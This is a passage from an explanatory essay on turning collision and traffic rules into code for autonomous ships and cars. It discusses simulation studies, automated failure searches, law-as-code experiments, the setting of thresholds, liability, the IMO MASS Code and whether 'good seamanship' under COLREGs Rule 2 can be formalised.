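In the fourth test, half a mile was enough for the container ship's program but not for the tanker's. The container ship's program at first detected no danger, then wavered, and turned the ship to starboard late. This turn took it into the tanker's domain, so the tanker also turned to starboard instead of holding its course. The container ship then turned back to port to keep the tanker just outside its own small domain.

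Neither setting was unreasonable. Weber and colleagues cite an analysis of real manoeuvres in Norwegian waters in which ships passed each other at an average of about 0.6 nautical miles, with wide variation. The danger came from the difference between the settings. When the passing distance is acceptable under only one ship's setting, the other ship starts to manoeuvre, even if it is required to hold its course. Two individually reasonable settings can therefore be unsafe together, and making one more cautious can widen the difference.

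Giving every ship the same settings would not solve the whole problem. In the first overtaking test the domains were almost identical, but because they were smaller to port, each program favoured keeping the other ship to port. The container ship therefore tried to pass to starboard of the tanker, but the tanker also turned to starboard. In head-on meetings, the same lopsided shape made both ships turn to starboard and pass safely. Weber and colleagues ask whether a ship that must hold its course needs different settings from one that must give way.

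They also ran three situations with three ships each, which human crews had already handled in an earlier project.

| Location | Conflict | Starting distances (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Anholt | one ship must give way to a second, with little room to starboard, while a third must give way to it | 4.6 to 10 |
| Fehmarn | one ship overtakes another, and both must give way to a third beside a prohibited military area | 2.1 to 10.9 |
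| Halland | one ship overtakes another while meeting a third head-on, with little room to the east | 2.9 to 12.3 |

The domains reached either 0.31 to 0.39 or 1 nautical mile ahead, and the ships acted 12 or 18 minutes before the closest approach. For Halland, the researchers also tried all six ways of mixing AIM with SHIPMAN, a simpler program that reacts when another ship comes within 30 or 40 ship lengths. Some combinations produced erratic tracks, but others produced orderly ones, including runs that mixed the two programs and used AIM's smaller domains. The human crews' tracks were orderly in all three situations, even though people also differ in how close they like to pass.

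The researchers compared the tracks by eye and did not count near misses or violations, so the study shows that mismatched settings can cause dangerous manoeuvres, but not how often. Some of the erratic behaviour also arose because AIM planned from its new route after each manoeuvre and kept no record of the encounter that had led to it, so two ships could keep replanning around each other. However, the simulated sea was calm, with no current and almost no sensor error, and real conditions would probably make the results worse.

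A proof about one ship can't reveal this kind of failure unless it includes the other ship's program. Testers therefore need to run a controller against others with different but plausible settings, as well as against ships with human crews.

### Searching for failures automatically

Even two ships can meet in too many ways for a tester to try them all. In *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues (2022) used the results of earlier simulations to choose the next one. They wrote requirements for safe distance, the COLREGs and completing the mission as formulas, and calculated the robustness of each simulated encounter, meaning how far it was from a violation.

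A Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates the score of every untested encounter from these scores, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. If the ship kept a margin of 40 metres when another approached at 10 knots and 15 metres at 12 knots, the model predicts a dangerously small margin at 13. The program then simulates an encounter with a low estimate or high uncertainty, updates the model and repeats. It stops when it finds a violation or has covered all the encounters to a chosen level of confidence. Torben and colleagues tested the collision-avoidance system of a small, fast vessel this way and found failures that would have been hard to find by hand.

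Such models usually assume that similar encounters have similar scores, but this can fail at a threshold. If a ship's controller classifies a bearing of 4.9 degrees as head-on and 5.1 degrees as crossing, the ship's behaviour may change abruptly between two encounters that are almost identical in the model. Testers should therefore add encounters on both sides of every threshold.

*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* uses a search for failures during training. In each round, the program looks for movements that keep the other ship within its own duties but make the learning ship break a give-way rule, and adds these encounters to the training set. The researchers compared agents trained this way with agents trained on random encounters, using ten random seeds for each method. They tested both groups on 10,000 random encounters and 10,000 from the searches.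 The ranges in the table cover three search methods.

| Test encounters | Training | Rule applied | Obeyed when it applied | Obeyed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | random | 21% | 78.3% | 95.7% |
| Random | with search | 33–38% | 89–90% | 96–97% |
| From searches | random | 66% | 35.9% | 57.6% |
| From searches | with search | 47–50% | 72–73% | 87% |

The overall figures for the random encounters are almost the same because the rule never applied in most of them. When it did apply, agents trained on random encounters broke it about twice as often as the other agents. This is the most convincing result, since the agents that did worse had trained on this kind of encounter. The difference was larger in the other test, partly because its encounters came from the other agents' training sets, which gave those agents an advantage.

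With this improvement, however, ships reached their goal in only about 45% of the random-encounter runs, down from 75%, partly because they made wider detours.

Automated searches only verify the controller, but the failures they find can also help validate the formula. A tester can show each failure to an officer without revealing the formula's result. If the officer thinks the ship acted correctly, the formula is wrong.

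### Signs of a faulty formula

If competent operators constantly violate a formula, the formula may be wrong. In recorded traffic, 37% of vehicles broke the safe-distance formula of Maierhofer and colleagues, so it needs a closer look. But a high violation rate can also mean that drivers really are breaking the rule. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a collection of drone recordings from Chinese junctions, found that violation rates differed strongly from place to place. The highest rate of possible wrong-way driving was 4.28% of motor vehicles, in Xi'an. That figure doesn't justify relaxing the ban on wrong-way driving, but an expert should check the recordings for errors in the road map.

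Formal rules that a ship cannot satisfy all at once are another sign that the formalization is incomplete. The falsification study avoided such conflicts by including only one other ship. The conflicts may come from the COLREGs themselves, but if human crews regularly resolve such encounters, as they did in the Swedish simulations, they are using something the formulas leave out.

A formula is also suspect if a difference of a few metres changes its result, or if it scores a strange manoeuvre above an ordinary one. Both happened when Pedersen and colleagues at the ship-certification company DNV simulated a ship that met one vessel head-on while another crossed from its port side. The ship had to turn for the first vessel and hold its course for the second, and neither of the other vessels took any action. The table gives robustness scores from −1 to 1, where a score above 0 means the ship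 obeyed the rule.

| Rule | Other vessel | Turn to starboard | Full circle, then turn to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (responsibility) | crossing | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| 8 (action to avoid collision) | crossing | −0.13 | 0.01 |
| 8 (action to avoid collision) | head-on | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 14 (head-on) | head-on | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 17 (holding course) | crossing | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores of −0.02 and 0.01 could change sign if the protected areas around the ships were slightly larger or smaller. The ship also got full marks for holding its course after turning through 360 degrees. Rule 17 lets a ship manoeuvre once the other has failed to give way, so the circle may be defensible, but it also brought the ship closer to the vessel ahead before the ship turned away. Pedersen and colleagues have left interviews with experienced navigators for later work. A controller trained to satisfy the formulas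 would learn to make such circles, so the formulas would have to change if most navigators preferred the plain turn to starboard.

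## Who chooses the threshold and who answers for it

Tests can show that a threshold is wrong, but somebody still needs the authority to set a better one. Krasowski and Althoff themselves chose how far their simulated ship must turn and how close it may pass, and published both values so that others could object. In a commercial controller, the person who enters such a number may not realise that choosing it means interpreting a law, and people who encounter the vehicle or ship may never learn the number.

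### Speeding tickets from 52 programmers

Speed limits should be the easiest traffic rule to automate, because they already contain a number. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this with 52 programmers, who all worked from the same data on a Toyota Prius's speed during an hour-long commute and the limit on each stretch of road. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks to write software that found violations and issued mock tickets.

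One group had to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. A third group received a spoken briefing and a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* gives the range of results, from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The specification narrowed the differences between programs but did not remove them. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues later wrote in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets in the hour, on a route where at most two police cars were on duty on any day.

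The speeds and limits were the same for everyone, but the programs differed because the programmers had to answer questions that had never come up under the law. Suppose the sensor takes one reading a second and the car exceeds the limit for a total of nine minutes over three separate stretches. A program that counts each reading as an offence issues 540 tickets, one that counts each stretch issues three, and one that also tolerates an excess of 10 mph may issue none. A police officer with a speed gun never faces this choice, because the officer takes a reading and stops the driver once. Officers also apply their own tolerances, and some tolerance is hard to avoid, since the Prius exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit.

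Afterwards the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exemption for herself.

The students were issuing imaginary tickets, but controller designers must also decide what counts as one violation. Krasowski and Althoff counted a failure to hold course once every ten seconds, but a missed give-way manoeuvre only once. If a designer uses such counts as penalties in training, the controller will learn to treat failing to hold course as far more serious than failing to give way, although the COLREGs do not rank the two duties.

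### Adding a lawyer to the team

One possible remedy is to have a lawyer help with the programming. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 15 teams, who had up to five hours to turn part of the US bankruptcy code into a program that advises debtors. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student.

The extract covers three kinds of debt that bankruptcy normally does not cancel: debts from fraud, child support or alimony, and student loans. Courts agree that each debt needs its own assessment, so this part should have been easy to program. Only two of the 15 programs got it right, one from each type of team. Several teams of computer scientists believed that people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. The law students generally understood the rule, but their flowcharts and outlines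 often left out what should happen to someone with two kinds of debt. In half of the mixed teams, the law student did not help test the program.

The extract also contains the vague term "undue hardship". Bankruptcy can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause undue hardship, and American courts apply two different tests for this. The table shows how the teams handled the term.

| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only | With a law student |
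|---|---|---|
| Left for the user to interpret | 6 | 0 |
| Replaced with a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Removed, so that no student loan qualified | 1 | 0 |
| Turned into a stricter test | 0 | 5 |
| Referred to an outside lawyer | 0 | 1 |

No team of computer scientists recognised the phrase as legally ambiguous. The law students all did, but most then chose readings that a computer could apply cleanly. For example, one court test refers to a "minimal" standard of living, which many of them replaced with the federal poverty line. That was stricter than the courts, which have cancelled the loans of people above the line and allow debtors small comforts such as a television or a pet. The students chose it because an income figure was easier to program than a judgement about how somebody lives, not because they set out to be harsh.

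The convenient reading can also be too lenient, as when Krasowski and Althoff reduced "safe speed" to a maximum of 18 knots in any visibility. In both cases, nobody discussed the choice as policy because it looked like a programming decision.

Afterwards, 15 of the 19 computer scientists were willing to let court clerks use their program to decide real cases, but none of the six law students were. Two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners also refused. The successful mixed team had worked similarly. The law student read court decisions aloud and learned how the code worked, and the computer scientist asked questions that improved the design.

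Escher and colleagues warn against applying their results to companies with large budgets and long timelines. A project like Westhofen's, in which engineers and a law firm defined hundreds of terms, should do better than two students in an afternoon. But *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which legally trained people encoded the Australian Copyright Act and reached different results unless they first agreed on the key terms.

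### Who could choose

Legislators have the best claim to choose a threshold, because voters can remove them, but they sometimes write numerical rules badly. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examines the EU's rules on driving and rest periods for lorry and bus drivers, which computers enforce using records from the vehicles. It is often unclear how to apply these rules, so programmers end up deciding what is legal. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) describes mathematical problems in European traffic rules and adds that some could have gone unnoticed even if legislators had written the rules as code.

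Regulators can employ engineers, and they can revise a threshold faster than a parliament can. UN Regulation No. 157 applies the same published following distances to every manufacturer, but only up to 60 km/h, and the choice is harder above that speed. Standards committees have still more expertise, and the one that defined "well clear" for drones left a long record of its reasoning. But the companies that must meet such a standard also help write it, and most of the people exposed to the risk have no seat on the committee.

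Manufacturers know best what their vehicles can do, but they also gain most from a threshold that suits them. From October 2020, Tesla's driver-assistance software could roll through all-way stop junctions at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). It did so only if every road at the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good enough, and the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Many human drivers do the same, but the law requires a full stop, so Tesla was choosing how far to depart from a clear rule. In early 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature with a software update. Tesla said it knew of no crashes caused by the feature.

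An individual programmer can decide quickly and cheaply, but other people can't easily see the decision. Shay and her colleagues warned governments against outsourcing this work, because someone with the authority to make rules must decide small details of the code.

Fleet operators, who know their own routes and vehicles, can sometimes choose the threshold. American railways, for instance, can set their automatic brakes to enforce a cap of either 15 or 20 mph when trains run at restricted speed. The higher cap saves time, but a train's braking distance is almost 80% longer from 20 mph than from 15. The railway's customers and managers notice delays far more often than collisions, so they may prefer the higher cap.

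Users can also make some of these choices. Tesla lets drivers select a profile that affects how fast the car travels, and in October 2025 it added one called "Mad Max", which is faster than the existing "Hurry" profile. NHTSA contacted the company for information and said that the driver remained fully responsible for obeying traffic law. Drivers know how urgent their journey is, but they can't tell from a name like "Hurry" how far above the limit the car will go or how much closer it will drive to others. People in surrounding cars share the risk but have no say in the setting.

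Giving users a choice can also protect the company that offers it. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, describes an app, marketed as a "robot lawyer", that helped people appeal against parking tickets. Its terms required users to compensate the company for losses connected with their use of the service. A human lawyer, by contrast, must take responsibility for bad advice.

### From the driver's conduct to the car's design

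If a driver runs into the back of a lorry on a motorway, a court decides afterwards whether the gap the driver kept was a safe distance in that weather and behind that vehicle. The driver chose the gap on the spot and could have left more room.

An engineer may have chosen an automated car's following distance two years before a crash. Suppose the engineer chose 38 metres, the minimum a quick-reacting car needs at 130 km/h if the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If the vehicle ahead brakes at 9 m/s² instead, the automated car will hit the stationary vehicle at more than 35 km/h, even though it kept its 38 metres and braked exactly as designed.

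Nobody in the car chose the gap, and the program did not malfunction, so the court has to judge the engineer's assumption about other vehicles' brakes. That assumption applied to every journey of every car with that software, so an injured person has to argue that the design was defective. In many US states, they must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. Here, a gap of 47 metres would have been enough. The manufacturer might reply that few vehicles brake so hard, or that longer gaps invite other drivers to cut in. The jury then has to decide whether 38 metres was reasonable for the whole fleet.

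Setting a number therefore moves the judgement about what is reasonable from the driving to the design, where an injured person will find it harder to win a claim. A witness can describe a driver who was following too closely, but a claim about a braking assumption needs engineers, test data and the manufacturer's internal records. Few people would pay for that evidence over a damaged bumper. But a successful claim can have much wider effects, because it suggests that every car with the same software has the same defect.

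While a human still supervises the car, both kinds of fault can apply to one crash. In 2019, a Tesla with its driver-assistance system on was in a fatal collision after it drove off the end of a road while its driver was looking for a dropped phone. In August 2025, a Florida jury assigned two thirds of the fault to the driver and one third to Tesla, and awarded about $243 million against the company, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

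Newly Possible's *Ideal enforcement* points out that if every car were automated and programmed not to speed, there would be no ordinary speeding tickets. Officers and judges would then have no chance to excuse someone for speeding. A driver who speeds to hospital with a dying passenger can explain the emergency afterwards, but a car programmed to stay within the limit will do so even in an emergency, unless its designer thought of such cases.

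### Is meeting the number a defence?

If an offence consists only of breaching a numerical limit, staying within the limit is a complete defence. But many traffic rules combine a number with a general standard. Austrian courts, for instance, can require drivers to leave more than the reaction distance. At sea, Rule 2 of the COLREGs expressly keeps ships and their crews responsible for neglecting any precaution that ordinary seamanship requires, so a ship that kept its programmed distance could still be at fault.

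Product law, too, mostly treats compliance as evidence. Under US federal law, meeting a vehicle safety standard does not exempt a manufacturer from ordinary liability claims, unless those claims would defeat the purpose of the standard. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because the regulator had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems.

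The EU's new product liability directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. A manufacturer has a defence if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. This would protect the maker of an automated car if the law required a gap of exactly 38 metres, but it should not if 38 metres was only the minimum, since the car could have kept a larger gap. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement, a court presumes that it was defective.

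A manufacturer gets even less protection from a threshold it chose itself. Keeping to that threshold proves only that the car worked as designed, but the injured person's complaint is about the design.

It makes more sense to weigh a number by how well it fits the case than to make compliance with it a full defence. The Austrian reaction distance, for example, should carry little weight for a car that reacts much faster than a person. There is a case for a full defence, at least when a public authority has set the number. Manufacturers could plan and insure against their liability, and the authority could weigh the interests of all road users instead of leaving each jury to look at one crash. The main objection is that optimised controllers tend to settle exactly at the threshold. A full defence would reward this and remove the legal reason to keep a margin when the manufacturer learns that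 the number is too low.

### The 2026 code for autonomous ships

Shipping has the clearest written answer to who proposes, who approves and who is responsible. In May 2026 the IMO adopted its code for cargo ships that can operate remotely or autonomously. The code took effect on 1 July and is voluntary for now. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out a plan to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, after governments have gained experience with the code.

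Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a company seeking approval for a ship, the "submitter", describes what the ship will do, where, and which tasks software will perform. The submitter and the administration, the government authority of the country whose flag the ship flies, agree on the criteria for judging the ship, which should ensure the level of safety expected of a conventional one. The submitter then tests the systems in simulation and at sea before the administration grants final approval. If the submitter later changes the software, it should reconsider the description, and a major change also requires a new survey.

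The chapter on navigation sets no passing distance or turning angle, so the company and the administration have to decide them. Another administration could accept different values, and two approved ships might then meet while using different thresholds for "too close". In the Swedish simulations, such a difference was enough to make both ships manoeuvre dangerously.

A human master is always responsible for the ship, whoever or whatever is steering. The master may work from a control centre on land unless there are people on board. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment. The master must be able to intervene, and the controls for overriding the navigation system should be simple, take effect immediately and work independently of that system.

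This arrangement makes it easy to identify the responsible person, but that person may not have chosen the thresholds. For example, the program might treat half a nautical mile as a safe distance from a tanker when the master would prefer a full mile. The master first has to notice that the program isn't going to keep farther away. At 20 knots, the ship gets a third of a mile closer for every minute this takes. Under the code, operators need "ample time" and "sufficient information" to take over, but those phrases are as open to interpretation as the ones in the COLREGs.

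Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, analysed a late draft of the code and found a tension between its definition of "autonomous" as operating without human intervention and its requirement for constant human oversight. She doubts that a function can be completely autonomous under such rules. In practice, the better the program performs, the less practice the master gets, and the harder it is to step in during the rare encounter where the program's threshold is wrong.

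Responsibility extends beyond the master to the companies that develop, deploy or operate the software. They should be able to account for the software, and auditors should be able to trace it to them. The ship should also record enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions, and these records should be kept for at least 30 days and be available to investigators on request. These provisions would help a court find out who chose a passing distance, but the code has no chapter on how to divide compensation between the shipowner and the software company.

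### British and UN rules for automated driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shifts more responsibility away from the human. Each vehicle that the government authorises as self-driving must have a company responsible for keeping it safe and legal. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat generally commits no offence if the car drives badly. That person is still responsible for matters such as insurance, and for the driving once the system has properly handed back control.

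The act requires the government to publish safety principles but sets no distances or speeds itself. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. A self-driving vehicle travels "legally" under the act if its risk of committing a traffic offence is "acceptably low". The act allows some risk because no controller obeys every rule all the time, but somebody still has to decide how low is acceptable. The manufacturer will probably propose a figure and the authority will accept or reject it.

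If a vehicle breaks traffic law, the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame. In 2025 the government aimed to have the whole system operating in the second half of 2027.

The UN is also moving beyond the prescribed distances of Regulation No. 157. In January 2026 a UN working party approved the text of a broader regulation on automated driving, which was due for a vote in June. It relies on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. It also relies on audits of the manufacturer, tests, and reports on how the vehicles perform in use.

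Unlike a table of distances, such rules can cover cities, motorways and vehicles that nobody has designed yet. They also give the choice of numbers back to the manufacturer, so the outcome depends on how well the approval authority can challenge those numbers. An authority with few engineers may struggle to question an assumption hidden among thousands of parameters.

The United States generally has no such approval step. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can press for a recall if it later finds a safety defect. The recall over Tesla's rolling-stop feature came more than a year after the feature was first released.

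### Are unelected engineers making law?

*From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) argues that regulation by code is always more specific and less flexible than the law it implements, and that it lets engineers build in their own interpretation. If a fleet of a million cars keeps 38 metres because an engineer chose that figure, the engineer has more influence over what "safe distance" means on the road than most judges do, even though nobody elected the engineer or held a public hearing on the figure.

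However, unelected people have always made such choices. A police officer who ignores the first 10 mph above the limit is also setting a threshold, usually without telling anyone. A number in a program is at least the same for every driver, and Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation can reduce bias in enforcement. They still want to keep human discretion somewhere in the system, because legislators wrote many laws assuming that officers would enforce them only some of the time. The engineer's choice differs from earlier ones in its scale and in how easily everyone can overlook it.

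One reply to the objection is to publish the parameters. Shay and her colleagues recommended open code and a committee to set standards for automated enforcement. Publication would also help other controllers, since a ship's controller could plan for the passing distance set in another's. Companies may object that it would also help competitors, and few people will read a list of several hundred values. The list would be more useful if it gave the source of each value and showed which ones matter.

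Working out which thresholds matter is partly a technical job. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) took every reading of Italy's electoral law that a program could follow and applied it to the results of the 2022 general election, to measure how much the choice of reading mattered. A manufacturer could likewise test different thresholds on recorded traffic. Engineers can reasonably set a value that hardly affects the outcomes. If changing the minimum gap by 10 metres would reverse thousands of verdicts on whether a distance was safe, a public body should set it.

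Approval provides some democratic control, because a minister or agency has to answer for it. But the agency mostly sees evidence that the manufacturer selected, and the manufacturer may lobby for rules that suit its product. Pasquale gives the example of the maker of TurboTax, which spent millions of dollars opposing a simpler tax return that would have reduced the need for its tax software.

Review after incidents can reveal problems that the approval process missed, as long as the evidence still exists. If a fishing crew reports a near miss six weeks later, a ship that keeps its records for only 30 days may have deleted them. Review also comes too late for the first victims, and it works poorly for thresholds that matter only in rare emergencies.

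A more radical answer is to have parliament enact the program itself. *When logic lays down the law* sets out the objections that only programmers could read such a law, and that anyone who disagreed with a result could challenge only the law itself, since a court would have nothing left to interpret. It proposes the milder step of writing the numerical parts of such laws in precise mathematical language. That would suit driving hours and following distances, where a legislature can debate a figure and vote on it. It would help less with "ample time" or "good seamanship", where the first difficulty is deciding what to measure.

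## Can good seamanship be formalised?

"Good seamanship" is harder to formalise than "safe distance", because nobody can say in advance what it will require. It may require a turn, a radio message, an extra lookout or no action. Its legal basis is Rule 2 of the COLREGs, under which seafarers are responsible for neglecting precautions that no other rule mentions and are expected to depart from the rules in an emergency.

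### The two duties in Rule 2

Under paragraph (a), as printed in the Irish Statute Book, nothing in the rules excuses a ship, its owner, master or crew for neglecting a precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" or the particular situation calls for. Lawyers usually call this ordinary practice good seamanship. Miyoshi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Rules Required for Operating Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, give the example of keeping a safe distance from other ships at an anchorage.

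Paragraph (b) covers dangers and special circumstances that may make a departure from the rules "necessary to avoid immediate danger". For example, a ferry may have to hold its course for a ship crossing from port. If a sailing boat then capsizes straight ahead, the ferry would run down the people in the water by holding its course.

Porathe explains in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS* that a ship's officer must always follow the rules but must also depart from them when necessary to avoid an accident, so anyone who has had a collision has probably breached one paragraph or the other. The rule gives no distance or time at which to switch. A programmer therefore has to decide when the other rules stop applying and which precautions the ship must take while they do apply.

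### The Ever Smart and the Alexandra 1

The UK Supreme Court's *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd* (2021) shows how courts use such a standard. On the night of 11 February 2015, the container ship *Ever Smart* was leaving the port of Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates along a narrow channel. The oil tanker *Alexandra 1* was waiting for a pilot outside the entrance, moving slowly on a varying course. The crews could have seen each other's ships for about 23 minutes. During that time each ship stayed on a steady bearing from the other (its compass direction hardly changed), which is a sign of a coming collision. They collided just outside the channel, with the *Ever Smart* travelling at 12.4 knots and the *Alexandra 1* at 2.4 knots.

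The *Alexandra 1* had the *Ever Smart* on its starboard side, so under the crossing rules it had to keep clear. The High Court held that these rules did not apply, because the *Ever Smart* was following the rule for narrow channels and the *Alexandra 1* was not on a steady enough course to be "crossing". The court held that good seamanship governed the *Alexandra 1* instead. According to the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court clarifies the applicability of the Crossing Rules*, this meant steering to arrive on the starboard side of the channel. The Court of Appeal agreed.

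The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A crew may not notice that another ship is changing its heading, but they can check its bearing with a compass, so a steady bearing is enough and neither ship needs to be on a steady course. The tanker's owners had argued that good seamanship under Rule 2 could fill any gap. The court answered that it is safer for both crews to know which ship must keep clear than for each to take unspecified seamanlike action without knowing what the other will do. The narrow-channel rule takes over only when the ship entering the channel is on its final approach and adjusting its course to enter on the correct side.

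The judgment narrows the role of good seamanship, because courts should not rely on it when a definite rule fits. Jackson (2022), in *The Application of the Collision Regulations*, expects the judgment to become the leading authority on interpreting the COLREGs. The judgment also gives programmers something they can compute, since a bearing is an angle. However, a formula that predicts a collision by extending each ship's current course, as Krasowski and Althoff's does, may alternate between true and false as a slow ship's course wanders. That would partly restore the steady-course requirement that the court rejected.

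Expert seafarers advised all three courts on navigation and seamanship, but the judges themselves interpreted the rules. The practice of competent officers is therefore evidence of what Rule 2 requires, but a judge may still find that the practice falls short or that another rule applies.

The case then returned to the High Court to divide the liability again, by weighing how blameworthy each ship's faults were and how far they contributed to the collision. In 2022 Sir Nigel Teare, the original judge, reduced the *Ever Smart*'s share from 80% to 70%. The tanker had failed to keep clear, but EGA Legal's *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd* reports that he still considered the *Ever Smart*'s lack of a lookout a "gross" fault. The damage was about $9.3 million to the tanker and $2.5 million to the *Ever Smart*, according to the UK Supreme Court's case page. If the two claims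 are set against each other, the change reduces what the *Ever Smart*'s owners must pay from about $6.9 million to $5.8 million, before interest and costs.

Courts can therefore turn seamanship into a percentage, but only after a collision. In a later case involving the *Sydney* and the *Apollo*, somebody argued that the *Sydney* might have escaped by turning to port at the last minute. Clyde & Co's *High Court paves way for 100% apportionment of collision liability* (2023) reports that Teare considered the master's turn to starboard justified given the circumstances as they appeared to him at the time, even if hindsight favoured a turn to port. That makes the standard a little easier for a machine to meet, because the right action depends on information available before the collision, and a controller can record what information it had.

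### The argument against formalisation

The case against formalising Rule 2 runs as follows:

1. Good seamanship covers situations that nobody has foreseen.
2. Any finite set of rules leaves out some of those situations.
3. Rule 2(b) governs when to break the rules, and such an instruction cannot itself be a fixed rule.
4. Therefore no formal rule can capture Rule 2.

People sometimes draw the further conclusion that no machine can comply with it.

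A lot of good seamanship is routine. Every trained officer knows to leave room at an anchorage, for example, and a programmer can write that down. The argument for general rules applies only to seamanship that isn't routine. Rule 2 covers unforeseen situations because it refers to "special circumstances" without listing any, and Porathe adds that rules have to be general to remain valid as ships and training change.

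The claim about finite rules is true of lists but not of formulas. The braking formula for cars fits on one line and gives a safe distance for every pair of speeds, including pairs nobody has driven at. A program can likewise produce an action for every possible set of sensor readings. So even if nobody can list every situation in advance, a program may still be able to compute what to do in each one.

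A stronger version of this claim is that any fixed set of variables will leave out some fact that good seamanship depends on. Suppose a controller's state contains only the position, course and speed of every vessel, and a fishing boat is stopped half a mile away. On one day its crew are mending a net, and on another they are waving for help. Good seamanship calls for different actions, but the state is identical, so any formula that uses only this state must give the same answer on both days and be wrong on one of them. The designer can add a camera and a variable for people waving, but because "good seamanship" is open-textured, the same problem will arise in some other situation. Human officers have limited information too, but they can notice something that nobody told them to look for.

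Rule 2(b) is an exception with priority over other duties. It does not contradict itself, because it lets a ship break the other rules but not Rule 2(b). The Queensland researchers encoded exceptions of this kind for overtaking. A programmer could write: "If every action that the other rules allow leads to a collision, and some other action does not, take the other action." A computer can apply this fixed rule if it can predict where the ships will go.

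The difficulty is that nobody can predict for certain what the other ship will do. The program might estimate a 30% risk of collision if it obeys the rules and 10% if it departs from them, and somebody must decide whether that difference justifies a departure. The other ship may also depart from the rules at the same moment and turn the same way, which is a good reason to allow departures only when the danger is immediate. If this exception gives a bad result in some case, it needs another exception, and so on without end. Officers face the same regress and end it by judging each situation as it arises.

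A formula written today will probably disagree in some cases with what a court later calls good seamanship. But that doesn't mean no machine can comply. Officers comply without a formula, and a court looks at what they did, not at whether they could define the standard. A controller could in principle take all the right precautions too, whether a person wrote its rules or it learned them. However, nobody can prove that it complies with a requirement that nobody can write down. Engineers can prove that a ship never breaks the formulas for crossing and overtaking, but for the rest of Rule 2 they have to rely on tests and experts' opinions.

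The claim also has a legal version. Miyoshi and colleagues quote a 2018 position paper in which the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, said that unsupervised autonomous ships "would fall foul of Rule 2 in its current form". They also quote other lawyers who think the rule implies human or human-like judgement, which a remote operator might supply. This dispute is about who must exercise the judgement, and governments could settle it by amending the rule, without any change in what programs can do.

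### What programmers have encoded so far

*Quantitative Analysis of COLREG Rules and Seamanship for Autonomous Collision Avoidance at Open Sea* (He and colleagues, 2017) quantifies seamanship as well as the rules. As its title indicates, it covers only the open sea, not the coasts, channels and harbours where local practice matters most. *A Primitive-Based Approach to Good Seamanship Path Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels* (Stankiewicz and Kobilarov, 2021) builds paths from basic manoeuvres called primitives. Such a planner can produce only the paths its primitives allow, and a path does not include precautions such as calling the other ship by radio.

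Some of the formal rulebooks for ships also contain a version of Rule 2. The 180-second trigger for Krasowski and Althoff's emergency controller is one reading of "immediate danger", and Lercher and colleagues' ranking puts avoiding a collision first. Both deal with when one duty overrides another, as in Rule 2(b). Neither covers the precautions in Rule 2(a), such as slowing down near a boat whose crew seem confused. This is understandable, because a neglected precaution is harder to define in a simulator than a collision.

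*MASS COLREG and Technologies* describes an attempt to validate navigation algorithms on bridge simulators used to train ships' officers. The main difficulty was that the COLREGs are subjective and seafarers avoid collisions in many different ways. The "ordinary practice of seamen" and the "special circumstances of the case" proved a "huge challenge". Repeated testing, with experienced seafarers and programmers working together, helped most. Because seafarers' methods vary, there may be several seamanlike actions in one encounter. A program needs to find only one of them, but a tester who compares it with a single officer could mark a good manoeuvre as wrong.

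### Putting numbers into the COLREGs

One proposal is to rewrite the COLREGs with limits in miles, degrees and minutes. This would make programming easier, and the Swedish simulations with mismatched settings suggest that misunderstandings between ships would be less likely if they used the same numbers. The Supreme Court's preference for clear duties does not necessarily favour this proposal, because a duty can be clear without containing a number. Under the rule "Keep clear of the ship on your starboard side", for example, both crews know who must act, whatever the distance between them.

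Most seafarers who have been asked oppose formalising good seamanship. *Autonomous ships and the collision avoidance regulations* (Hannaford, Maes and Van Hassel, 2022) surveyed 223 licensed deck officers. They compared the original wording of several rules with a proposed amendment and chose which would better preserve safety once autonomous ships were at sea. The table gives the results for the proposals most relevant to this question. Officers not included in its figures rated the two versions equally.

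| Rule | Proposed addition | Preferred the original | Preferred the amendment |
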